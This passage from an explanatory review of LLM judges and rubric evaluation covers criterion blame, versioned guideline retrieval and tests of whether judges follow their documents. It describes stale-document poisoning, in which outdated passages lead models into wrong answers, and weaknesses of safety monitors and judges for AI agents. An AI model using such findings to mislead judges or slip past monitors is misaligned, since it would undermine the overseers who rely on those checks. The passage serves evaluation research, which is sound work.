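To find the responsible criteria, Asgari and colleagues used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. Imagine adding the criteria to the checklist in a random order. The verdict turns to "fail" at the first criterion that the answer doesn't meet, and each unmet criterion is equally likely to come first. If $F$ is the set of unmet criteria, the share of criterion $j$ is therefore

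$$\phi_j = \begin{cases} 1/|F| & \text{if } j \in F \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A criterion's share counts as credit when the answer is flawed and as blame when the answer is correct. If Answer B fails only "States the ten-year risk", that criterion gets one full point of blame. If the answer also fails "Recommends regular exercise", which the aspirin recommendation doesn't require either, each criterion gets half a point. In the security task, one set of 92 generated criteria received 34 points of blame from 36 correct reports, while the 72 hand-written criteria received one point. The Shapley values divide responsibility only among individual criteria. The separate experiments in the table compare content with rendering, aggregation and judge.

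The gap between the two columns probably overstates the advantage of human-written criteria. The person who wrote them knew which weaknesses the researchers had planted, while the model had only a description of each system. On two public datasets with human labels, the content of the criteria also mattered, but less consistently. Format mattered too in one of them, which tests whether answers stick to their sources. A judge using ten generic criteria passed 41 percent of the answers that people had judged faithful, but 75 percent when the same criteria were written as a paragraph. Asgari and colleagues attribute this to the judge weighing the paragraph as a whole instead of failing an answer over one borderline inference.

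The choice of judge model matters more when the criteria are vague. When Claude models rated reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities and only a 5 counted as a pass, the smallest model passed 12.5 percent of correct reports and the largest passed 79.2 percent. A vague criterion leaves part of the standard to the judge's training, and supplying a guideline is meant to avoid that.

### Can a judge write its own criteria?

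DeepSeek-GRM, which generates its own principles before it scores, grew out of a small experiment on this question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o write principles for each test question and then score the answers with them. They kept the principles that had led to scores matching the known correct result. They then tested two judges without principles, with principles the judge had written itself, and with the filtered ones:

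| Judge and test | No principles | Self-generated | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Chat Hard | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, IFEval | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Chat Hard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, IFEval | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Chat Hard contains pairs of answers that are hard to tell apart, and IFEval tests whether answers follow instructions. Self-generated principles barely changed the results, except for the weaker judge on Chat Hard. Filtered principles improved results by 1.2 to 8.9 points in all four cases.

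The filter used the correct results for the test questions themselves, so the filtered column shows that good principles can help, but not that a developer could find them without labels. For a revised guideline, the labels would have to reflect the new edition. Filtering aspirin principles with labels from 2016 would keep those that favor Answer A.

### One criterion at a time or all at once

A judge that returns all its verdicts together needs fewer calls than one that checks each criterion separately, but the verdicts can influence one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures this effect, called rubric interference, by comparing the two methods on the same answers. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, 88.7 percent of individual verdicts on HealthBench matched, but all the verdicts matched for only 36 percent of the conversations. Repeated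 runs of the same method agreed at least 98 percent of the time, so this wasn't random variation.

On a set of science questions scored from 0 to 4, the average difference between the two methods grew with the number of criteria, from 0.20 points with two to 0.36 with eight. Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed verdicts. Training the judge to match its own separate verdicts reduced the problem in most tests, but not for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench.

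Interference doesn't necessarily make the verdicts less accurate. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1, the reference judge, on 83.0 percent of HealthBench criteria when it checked them separately and on 81.5 percent when it checked them together. The smaller Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when it checked the criteria together. Interference may also affect the larger Claude models less. When Asgari and colleagues placed the same criterion in shorter and longer lists, 2.1 to 3.5 percent of the verdicts changed, about as many as changed between identical runs.

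*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two methods on 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion from seven benchmarks with human judgments. Its main aim was to test whether decision models, fast classifiers that return probabilities without written reasoning, could replace language models as judges. The decision models often could, whichever method the language models used. Separate checking raised the cost by much less than the number of calls would suggest. It also lets a developer revise one line of a checklist without affecting the verdicts on the others.

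Neither method fixes a badly written criterion, and a second judge may not expose it. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors that Jev, a decision model, made most confidently. The language models repeated 96 percent of those errors, but would have repeated only about 50 percent if their mistakes had been independent. They also gave lower scores than people did on most of the criteria with graded levels. One possible explanation is that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention.

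### Deriving the criteria again

When a guideline is revised, its criteria have to be derived again, and software can now do much of this work. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) built a system that processed 436 articles from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. A language model extracts criteria from each article and turns its treatment section into a decision tree, with branches for severity, other illnesses and earlier treatment. Fixed rules check for structural faults, such as a branch that ends without a treatment. Language models then compare the result with the source and correct any omissions or unsupported additions they find.

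The system also compares editions. Of 283 American articles that BMJ revised between December 2025 and September 2026, 140 contained substantive clinical changes. A developer who can identify these articles doesn't need to rebuild the criteria for the other 143.

The grading that follows is fairly accurate. An automated grader gave the same score as physicians, on a four-level scale, for 178 of 200 treatment plans. Bergamaschi and colleagues had adjusted the grader's prompt using the same 200 cases, so it may do worse on new ones. The figure also doesn't measure how often an extracted tree misstates the article.

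Detailed rubrics can take a lot of work to update when a guideline changes. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. About 42 percent of the criteria occur in only one case, and many name specific drugs, doses, laboratory thresholds or guidelines. If one threshold changes, a developer has to find every criterion that depends on it, including those that don't mention the guideline by name.

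Automatic checks have their own biases. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) uses a language model to compare draft criteria with retrieved medical sources, add missing facts and remove unsupported claims. The model is instructed to include an extra criterion rather than risk missing a clinical fact. That is reasonable for safety, but if an answer must meet every criterion to pass, each unnecessary one can cause correct answers to be rejected.

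Repeatedly asking a model to improve the criteria can make them worse. In the security task, Asgari and colleagues had Claude Opus review the hand-written criteria for gaps and ambiguities. After four rounds, the share of correct reports that passed had fallen from 97.2 percent to 5.6 percent in one run and 11.1 percent in another. Tests written by the model didn't reveal this kind of problem. In a separate attempt to repair generated criteria, the judge agreed with the model on at least 71 of the model's 72 test reports but still rejected 94 percent of the correct reports under those criteria. One revision based on 36 labeled reports raised the pass rate for correct reports from 5.6 percent to more than 80 percent.

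Of the safeguards tried, the most reliable combined two rules. One blocked changes that lost a unique catch or rejected a correct report in the labeled data, and the other froze criteria that came from people or from labels. When the guideline is revised, the frozen criteria may be the ones that have to change, and the old labels may now be wrong. A developer therefore needs to record which passage each criterion comes from, unfreeze the criteria whose passages have changed, and relabel the affected examples.

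*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an acceptance test for rubrics that score AI-written clinical notes. A clinician picks the best and worst of several notes and then writes a rubric. The rubric passes only if, over repeated runs, the best note's lowest score is higher than the worst note's highest score. According to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 20 clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics to get 1,646 accepted ones.

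For the 2022 aspirin criteria, this test would require Answer B to outscore Answer A in every run. The flat criterion also passes this test, so to reject it the developer needs additional answers for the 55-year-old at 12 percent risk and the 66-year-old who already takes aspirin.

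## Getting the version in force to the judge

Criteria from a superseded edition of a guideline can pass every acceptance test and still set the wrong standard. A developer with one guideline can check the edition by hand, but with a large library, software has to pick what the judge reads. In July 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the United Kingdom, had 300 general and clinical guidelines averaging 9,611 words. Together they contain about 2.9 million words, far too many to put into the prompt for every answer.

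### How retrieval works

Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, built a search system for these guidelines. It helps a language model answer clinicians' questions, but a system that supplies passages to a judge would take the same steps:

1. The software splits the guidelines into passages. It cuts at headings, divides passages longer than 600 tokens and merges those shorter than 200 with their neighbors. The 300 guidelines became 10,195 passages.
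2. It indexes each passage twice, by its words and by an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar numbers.
3. It converts the question into the same two forms and compares it with the passages.
4. It ranks the passages and puts the best few into the prompt.

The keyword comparison gives rare words more weight. If $n$ of the $N$ passages contain a word, the word's weight is

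$$\ln\left(\frac{N - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5} + 1\right)$$

With 10,195 passages, a drug name that occurs in ten of them gets a weight of 6.9, and a word that occurs in 5,000 gets 0.7. The embeddings help when a passage uses different words for the same thing, such as "myocardial infarction" for "heart attack".

The retrieval system ranked the right passage first for 81 percent of 7,901 test queries and in the top ten for 99.1 percent. Retrieval also raised the share of OpenAI's o4-mini's output that the source text supported by 64.7 percentage points, to 99.5 percent. But this measure compares the answer only with the passage. Lewis and colleagues downloaded the guidelines on 16 July 2025, so an answer that repeats a passage NICE has since withdrawn would score just as well.

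For a judge, the developer also has to decide whether to search with the question alone or with the answer too. Including the answer can find rules that the question doesn't mention, such as a warning about a drug the answer recommends, but it could also favor the wrong edition. Answer A, which tells the 62-year-old to decide with a doctor, is worded much like the 2016 rule for that age group, so searching with it may retrieve that rule, which supports Answer A.

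### What versions add

Neither index represents whether a passage is still in force. This is especially a problem in law, where a provision keeps its number while its content changes. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) gives the example of article 219 of the French tax code, whose standard corporate tax rate was 33⅓ percent in 2018, then 31, 28 and 26.5 percent, and has been 25 percent since 2022. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text to work from.) Two versions may differ by a single number, so their embeddings are almost the same. The main tax code has 5.69 versions per article on average, and article 81 has 94.

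Choosing between them takes dates. If a version takes effect on date $s$ and ends on date $e$, it governs a question about date $t$ when

$$s \le t < e$$

Here $t$ is the date the question is about, which may differ from the date it is asked. A question asked today about a company's 2018 taxes needs the 2018 rate. A developer who wants to know whether a medical assistant followed the guidelines in 2021 has to give the judge the 2016 aspirin edition.

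The newest text can also be the wrong one to use because it hasn't taken effect yet. The French corpus includes versions that legislators have adopted but that take effect as late as 2031. Other amendments change one paragraph and leave the rest in force, so the judge needs parts of both documents. A date filter also can't choose between jurisdictions. A library that contains British and American guidelines may have two current recommendations for the same patient.

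Recent models often fail to work out from the text which version of a rule applies. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs rules, drawn from 644 official documents issued between 1969 and 2025. When questions gave the date indirectly, such as "three years later", accuracy on finding the right version reached 59.7 percent. In another task, where the prompt stated a version that didn't govern the question, accuracy reached only 26.7 percent. The models were writing answers rather than judging them, but a judge with the wrong version in its prompt would also have to notice that it doesn't apply.

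### Search by topic, then select by date

Cymbler and colleagues split the work in two. Ordinary search finds the relevant articles, and a lookup then selects the version of each article that was in force on the date in the question. They tested this with eleven models on 209 questions about tax thresholds and rates. An answer had to give both the right article and the right value:

| What the model received | Correct answers |
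|---|---|
| The question only | 3.0% |
| The current version of the right article | 2.7% |
| Five articles found by search, each in the version for that date | 98.3% |
| The right article, in the version for that date | 99.1% |

The low scores in the first two rows don't show how often such failures occur in practice, because Cymbler and colleagues removed questions that any of the models could answer from memory and kept almost only questions whose answer no longer appears in the current text. As they acknowledge, an index of current law can't return a version it doesn't contain. The bottom two rows are more informative because they show that search did almost as well as supplying the right article once the index held every version and a lookup handled the dates. The 0.8-point gap came mainly from two questions for which the search missed the right version. The other errors occurred even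 with the right text in the prompt. The search had some help from the article number, which 84 percent of the questions included.

The method also relies on French legal records, which give the start and end dates of every version and link all versions of an article with an identifier. But the two aspirin editions have different titles, so a developer would have to record that one replaced the other.

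A program scored these answers by matching article numbers and values. Cymbler and colleagues avoided a language-model judge because it might accept an outdated rate that matched its memory. A reward model without the right version in its prompt could make the same mistake.

### What an outdated passage does

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often an old document makes a model abandon a correct answer. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform rules where official guidance had changed. They first asked the model about each case without a document. If it answered correctly, they asked again with a passage stating the old guidance.

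With an old document in the prompt, a Qwen model gave a wrong answer 37 percent of the time and a Llama model 30 percent. When the prompt also told them to follow the document, the rates rose to 75 and 66 percent. Old documents misled more knowledgeable models too. With one, GPT-5.5 got 74 of 83 medical questions wrong that it had answered correctly without one.

These models wrote answers, so the rates may differ for judges. Still, a judge that reads documents needs the same instruction that caused the damage, because the design depends on the judge following the text. With current documents, the models in the study followed the text in 97 to 100 percent of trials. A developer who wants a judge to follow the text that closely has to make sure it is the right text.

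Stating when a guideline stopped applying works better than just printing a date on the passage. For 50 of the changes in guidance, Ahmed and colleagues showed the models the same old passage with two different dates for the question, one before the change and one after. The date alone made only a small difference. But when the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched in 47 cases when a sentence gave this information and in all 50 when a small table did. Smaller models improved less.

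A developer could therefore attach a line such as "Replaced in April 2022" to every passage of the 2016 aspirin edition, including those far from the notice at the top of the page. This also works better than favoring newer documents. Ranking by recency as well as relevance reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could move the old document up. Preferring newer text would also give the wrong rate for a question about 2018.

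### Scorers that retrieve their rules

Several systems already use retrieval to score answers or behavior, but they hardly deal with versions. *G-CARL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to explain medical reports to patients. Part of the model's reward comes from fact-checking. A language model splits each answer into claims and writes a search query for each one. The system searches about 20,000 drug label entries, 18,200 textbook passages and 16,000 guideline passages. A verifier then checks whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the claim is relevant to the patient. The relevance check keeps the trained model from being rewarded for true but pointless statements.

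A claim is valid if it passes both checks. Let $P$ be the share of claims that are valid, and let $C$ be the number of valid claims divided by a target for that case, capped at 1. The fact-checking reward is

$$R = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

Suppose a correct answer about aspirin makes six claims and the target is five. If the verifier accepts all six, the reward is 1. If the guideline index still contains the 2016 edition and the verifier rejects two of the claims because of it, $P$ falls to 0.67, $C$ to 0.8 and the reward to 0.73.

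Outdated guidance can also enter through the judge. When the search finds no explicit evidence, the verifier may accept a claim that reflects "established medical consensus", so that the model is not penalized for ordinary medical knowledge that no passage states. But after a guideline changes, the consensus the verifier learned may be the old recommendation. In that case, a failed search leads to a reversion, a verdict that follows the judge's prior, and the reward does not show that this happened.

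Without retrieval, the share of supported claims in the trained model's answers fell from 96.6 to 94.3 percent. Xie and colleagues didn't test what happens when a source changes, and they don't describe any handling of dates or editions. Their collection combines drug labels, textbooks and guidelines, so a textbook passage could continue to support a claim that a guideline now rejects.

*RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety monitor for AI agents that chooses which policies to read before it judges. The monitor reads a record of what an agent did and a list of short descriptions of what each policy covers. It requests the full text of up to five policies, then labels the behavior safe or unsafe. Its training rewarded it for choosing the right policy as well as for giving the right label.

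Reinforcement learning raised the monitor's rate of retrieving the right policy from about 94.4 to 98.5 percent, while the average number of policies it requested grew from 1.9 to 3.2. A choice counted as correct if the right policy was anywhere in the requested set, so some of the gain may come from requesting more policies. The monitor requested made-up decoy policies less than 1 percent of the time. It found the right policy 99.4 percent of the time with a library of 10 policies and 97.1 percent with a library of 50.

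The other policies in these libraries covered unrelated activities or were synthetic decoys. Two editions of one policy would have nearly the same description, so the monitor would have no basis for choosing between them unless the developer added dates. This design handles differences in jurisdiction better, because the developer can write in the description that a policy covers only British customers.

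*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses the answer being judged as a query to search the policy text. One language model then argues that the answer breaks the rules, and another defends it. After two rounds, a judge scores the answer from 1 to 3 for rule-breaking and from 1 to 3 for practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 means "unsafe", and 4 means "borderline". An answer that plainly breaks a rule but poses little practical danger gets 3 + 1, so it is only borderline. Because the retrieved policy text controls only part of the verdict, this formula is a poor fit for a document like a style guide.

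Suleymanov and colleagues replaced the safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and tested the system on 100 edits without retraining it. It judged 90 percent correctly, as did gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that takes a policy in its prompt. The ordinary model underneath the system scored 86 percent, so debate and retrieval accounted for at most four more correct judgments. Vandalism is also fairly easy to recognize without Wikipedia's rules, and the new policy covered a new subject rather than reversing an old rule. In another test, a legal expert agreed with 93.9 percent of the system's results on 33 privacy and copyright cases, but reviewed its verdicts and reasoning instead of deciding the cases independently.

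### When the amendment record has gaps

A lookup by date depends on an accurate record of each version, which takes work to keep. Some publishers issue amendments as instructions, such as "in section 4, replace '10 percent' with '12 percent'", and somebody has to merge them into the current text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Prior and colleagues in which language models did this for statutes. The merged text matched the official one exactly in 50 percent of cases with one amendment and in 21 percent with a chain of amendments. Some of the differences may be harmless, but a developer has to check to know which.

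Shah and colleagues asked what a judge does when the record misses a replacement. If the judge also reads the documents, it could notice that one document replaces another. If it relies on the record, it passes the same outdated answers that a simple lookup would.

They used Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define internet standards. The publisher's index lists which RFC replaced which, so the correct verdicts need no human labels. For each of 48 replacements, the test asks which document specifies a certain topic on a certain date, and supplies an answer for the judge to check. The email standard RFC 2821, which RFC 5321 replaced in 2008, gives three of these items, and a different pair gives the fourth:

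| Item | Answer cites | Date in question | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | RFC 2821 | After the replacement | Reject |
| Control | RFC 5321 | After the replacement | Accept |
| Date control | RFC 2821 | Before RFC 5321 existed | Accept |
| Decoy | RFC 6810, which RFC 8210 updated without replacing | After the update | Accept |

The date control identifies a judge that rejects every old document, and the decoy identifies one that rejects a document whenever a newer one on the same subject exists. The number of faults caught would not reveal either error. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults but also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls. Adding two worked examples to its prompt reduced the false alarms to five.

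The judges saw each document's title, date and abstract, minus any sentence in the abstract that mentioned the replacement. In most conditions they also saw a line from the amendment record. A fault counted as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

With a correct record, Gemma 4 26B caught 47 of the 48 faults, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all of them. The judges had wrongly flagged six to nine of the 48 decoys without the record, but with it Claude flagged four and the others flagged none.

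Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, chosen at random. For those 24, the record now listed the old document as "in force". They also tried three other ways of presenting the same gap. The table gives the number of faults caught out of 24:

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labeled an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
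|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record at all. The judges passed nearly all the answers they missed without comment, including all 23 that Gemini missed. They caught far fewer faults than from the texts alone, even though "No replacement recorded" is a true statement about the record.

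Trusting the record was reasonable, since nothing in the prompt suggested it had gaps. The warning and the "unverified note" label restored most of the catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but few for Gemma. Claude's gains weren't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The false alarms returned too. With the warning, GPT-5.5 flagged eight decoys and Gemini six, the same as without a record. Claude went from four to seven. The record was correct about every decoy, so a judge that weighed it against the texts had no new reason to flag them. It seems more likely that these judges stopped relying on the record and went back to the texts.

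Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on which documents the answers cite. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 answers cite a replaced document and the record lists 90 of those replacements. At Gemini's rates, the warning would catch about nine more outdated answers. If 50 of the 900 correct answers cite documents that, like the decoys, have a later update, it would also wrongly reject about six of those answers. If all 900 do, it would wrongly reject about 112.

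When the judges relied on the texts, they seem to have looked for resemblance. They flagged a decoy only when its title nearly matched the newer document's. When a replacement had a different title, Gemma caught only two of 15 faults and Claude seven, compared with 29 and 30 of 33 when the titles nearly matched. RFCs often repeat the title and much of the abstract of the document they replace, but a contract amendment may look nothing like the contract, so judges may miss more replacements there.

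An extra reason code, which let the judges report a conflict between the record and the texts, helped explain why some faults had gone unreported. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, so it had often detected the conflict. GPT-5.5 used it twice, Gemma three times and Claude never.

The losses recurred when Shah and colleagues removed a second random set of links. Gemini fell from 22 catches to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12 and Gemma from 17 to 0. But the two sets shared half their links, so the result rests on 36 replacements in all. In the pilot, with another set of links, Claude had lost only one of 11 catches, so the differences between judges are uncertain. Shah and colleagues tried one wording of each label and ran the label comparison on only one set. The test uses abstracts instead of full documents and covers only complete replacements. It also removes links at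 random, while real records are more likely to lack recent amendments or everything from a particular publisher. Some of the false alarms are debatable. All four judges flagged RFC 6810, and a reader might also prefer RFC 8210, which contains a newer version of the same protocol.

These judges reviewed citations, and their verdicts weren't used for training. If such verdicts were used as rewards, a silent pass would be worse than a missed warning, because training would reinforce the outdated answer.

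### What a lookup by date can and cannot do

With a complete record, a lookup flags every replaced document and no current ones. It returns the same result each time, takes almost no compute, handles questions about past dates, and works even when two documents look alike. The four judges, given the same record, could at best match it. So there is little reason to show a judge several editions and have it choose. The lookup can select the edition that applies and pass only that one to the judge.

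The lookup needs a topic, a date and a jurisdiction. Search has to find the topic, and someone or something has to work out the date if the question says "the year after we opened". If the record lists only whole documents, the lookup can't show which paragraphs a partial amendment changed. The judge still has to read the aspirin recommendation to decide whether it covers a particular 55-year-old and whether an answer complies with it.

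A lookup can't find gaps in its own record either. A judge can help find them if it reads the texts without seeing the record. Gemini and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of the 24 missing replacements this way. Whether one document replaced another doesn't depend on the answer being scored, so the judge can compare each likely pair once, when a new document arrives. A person can then check the pairs it flags, discard the false alarms and add the real replacements to the record before the next answer is scored.

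## How to tell whether a judge follows the document

Suppose the lookup works and the judge receives the 2022 aspirin edition. It correctly picks Answer B, but it might have done so from what it learned in training. To find out whether the verdict depends on the text, a developer has to change the text and check whether the verdict changes.

A judge follows a document if its verdict on a fixed answer changes when an edit to the document changes the right verdict, and stays the same when an edit doesn't. Let $J(D)$ be the judge's verdict under document $D$, and $J^*(D)$ the right verdict under that document. For two documents $D$ and $D'$, following requires

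$$J(D) = J(D') \quad\text{if } J^*(D) = J^*(D')$$

$$J(D) = J^*(D) \ \text{ and } \ J(D') = J^*(D') \quad\text{if } J^*(D) \neq J^*(D')$$

One edit can test both conditions. Raising the age limit in the 2022 recommendation from 60 to 65 means that people aged 60 to 64 now get an individual decision. The short answer "I would advise you not to start" then becomes wrong for the 62-year-old but remains right for a 70-year-old. A judge that merely reacts to altered wording will misjudge the answer for one of these patients.

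In a swap test, the judge scores the same answer under two documents that require opposite verdicts. The flip rate is the share of items on which the verdict changes as the documents require.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose a revision changes the right verdict on 50 of 1,000 test items. A judge that perfectly applies the old text still scores 95 percent overall, and so does a judge that reads the new text but makes random errors on 5 percent of all items. The two differ sharply on the 50 changed items, where the first scores zero and the second about 95 percent.

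The developer needs to test the 50 items whose correct verdict changed under both editions. If the developer tests them only under the new edition, a judge that has memorized that edition gets all 50 right without reading it. With both editions, a judge that ignores the document gives the same verdict on an item both times, so it gets exactly half the verdicts right and no item right under both editions.

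More generally, if a judge gets a share $a$ of the items right, it gets between $2a - 1$ and $a$ of the pairs right (or between 0 and $a$ if $a$ is below one half). For example, a judge that gets 90 percent of the items right gets 80 to 90 percent of the pairs right. At 60 percent of items, the range is 20 to 60 percent of pairs.

Even when experts applied the right document, a judge's agreement with them can also come from features that have nothing to do with the standard. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on surface features of answers, such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. On pairs from four public test sets, the classifiers picked the preferred answer 55 to 67 percent of the time, with the highest figure on MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. In RewardBench, a common test for reward models, always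 choosing the shorter answer is right for 59.7 percent of pairs.

A judge's citations don't show whether it follows the document either. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a safety guard that reads a list of policies and names the one a text violates. The guard named the right policy 91 to 95 percent of the time, but replacing that policy with a permissive version changed only 7.1 percent of its "unsafe" verdicts.

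### Older and invented editions

The current edition is often the least informative one to test with, because a recent model may have learned it in training. A test case could describe a 55-year-old with a ten-year risk of 12 percent and no raised risk of bleeding, and offer three answers: start aspirin, decide with your doctor, or don't start. The two real editions require different answers, and the developer can write a third edition that advises everyone aged 50 or older against starting.

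| Edition supplied | Right answer | Judge that remembers 2016 | Judge that remembers 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Start | Start | Decide with your doctor |
| 2022 | Decide with your doctor | Start | Decide with your doctor |
| Invented | Don't start | Start | Decide with your doctor |

Each judge that relies on memory gets one row right. The 2022 row alone would make the last judge look perfect. The invented edition shows that both rely on memory, since neither could have learned its rule in training.

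If a developer invents an edition by changing the recommendation but leaves the old rationale or summary table in place, the document contradicts itself, and a judge that relies on the unchanged part is still following the text. An absurd rule may also look like a typo. The 2016 edition avoids both problems because experts wrote it as a consistent whole, though a judge may have memorized parts of it.

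### Tests that change the standard

The simplest test replaces the reference answer, which states the standard in a few words. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) take a question with its original reference answer and add a swapped one. For a question about a goalkeeper, for example, they swap Gianluigi Buffon for Jens Lehmann. They also write one candidate answer to match each reference. The judge grades both candidates against both references, giving four verdicts per question. A candidate counts as correct if it matches the reference supplied, even if that reference is false.

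With $N$ questions, the judge gives $2N$ verdicts with each set of references. The two accuracies are

$$A_o = \frac{\text{right verdicts with the original references}}{2N} \qquad A_s = \frac{\text{right verdicts with the swapped references}}{2N}$$

The accuracy gap is $A_o - A_s$. A judge that knows the original answers and grades only from memory scores 100 percent with the original references and 0 with the swapped ones, a gap of 100 points. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because a judge that approves everything also has one, scoring 50 percent both times. The test involves only matching an answer to a reference, so it doesn't measure whether a judge can apply a rule with conditions and exceptions.

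Reversing a criterion is closer to changing the rule. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations, kept the answers fixed and used a small language model to reverse the meaning of the criteria. A judge's score is the share of its verdicts that reverse. This tests each criterion separately, but a reversed verdict isn't necessarily right, because a judge that is wrong under both versions also reverses its verdict.

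To test a judge that uses a list of rules, *LPG* (2026) removes only the rule that a text violates, so that the right verdict changes from "unsafe" to "safe". A judge that calls everything safe would always pass this test, so the developer should count only texts that the judge flagged under the full list, as *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* does.

A verdict that stays "unsafe" after the rule is removed is also ambiguous. The judge may not be using the list, or it may treat harmful behavior as forbidden even when no rule mentions it. Replacing the rule with one that explicitly permits the behavior removes this ambiguity and keeps the list's length and the rule's position the same.

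Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) score the same item under several policies in *PolicyShiftGuard*. Their benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 265 images and 2,000 combinations of an image and a set of policies. A photo that shows a recognizable face passes a policy for sharing pictures on social media but fails one for street-view maps. Three models recorded the facts about each image, such as whether it shows a face or a license plate, and a program then applied each policy's rule to the majority answers, so any change in the label comes from the rule and not from a second look at the image.

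For each image and type of risk, the benchmark forms every pair of policies that require opposite verdicts. If $F_g$ is the set of these pairs in group $g$, and $G$ is the set of groups that have at least one, the Policy Shift Score (PSS) is

$$\mathrm{PSS} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\frac{1}{|F_g|}\sum_{(i,j) \in F_g} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]\;\mathbb{1}[\hat y_j = y_j]$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the judge's verdict on item $i$, $y_i$ is the right verdict, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

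Suppose three policies block an image and one allows it. A judge that always blocks gets three of the four verdicts right and has an F1 of 0.86. But all three pairs of disagreeing policies include the one that allows the image, which the judge gets wrong, so the judge's PSS is zero. Averaging within each group first keeps images with many policies from dominating the result.

The PSS doesn't measure whether rewording a policy would also change the verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests both edits that change a policy's meaning and edits that don't. When a strict policy became lenient, 32 to 71 percent of verdicts changed, almost all of them from "unsafe" to "safe". Moving the exceptions to another place in the policy, with no change in meaning, still changed 6 to 9 percent of verdicts. Verdicts should move toward "safe" under a more lenient policy, but it's hard to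 tell how many should change without a correct verdict for every item. A judge that changed 32 percent may have missed many cases, or the lenient policy may have required no more than that.

Matched controls provide those right verdicts. With the date controls of Shah and colleagues, which cite a replaced internet standard for a date when it was still in force, subtracting the false alarms from the catches gives a single score:

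$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{\text{faults caught}}{\text{faults}} - \frac{\text{correct answers flagged}}{\text{correct answers}}$$

Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults but also flagged 43 of 48 correct answers, so it scored −2 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored +92 points on the first 24 replacements. This kind of control rules out only the shortcut it targets, so a developer has to think of each shortcut before testing for it.

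The scores that four simple judges would get show why one measure is rarely enough. The table assumes that the second judge's memory matches the original standard and that the third never objects to anything:

| Judge | Accuracy gap | Verdicts that reverse with the criterion | "Safe" after rule removal, all unsafe items | Pair score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the document | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 |
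| Uses only its memory | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0 |

The accuracy gap and the rule-removal test each give at least one of the useless judges the same score as the first judge. The remaining three measures separate the first judge from every other judge. Random guessing gets 25 percent of pairs right, so a pair score near zero suggests that a judge is giving a fixed verdict rather than guessing.

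### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues give the two halves of the definition separate measures. Invariance $S$ is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same. Sensitivity $R$ is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes. They edited the answers and kept the criterion fixed, but the measures carry over to edits of the document:

$$S = \Pr\big[J(D) = J(D') \,\big|\, J^*(D) = J^*(D')\big]$$

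$$R = \Pr\big[J(D) \neq J(D') \,\big|\, J^*(D) \neq J^*(D')\big]$$

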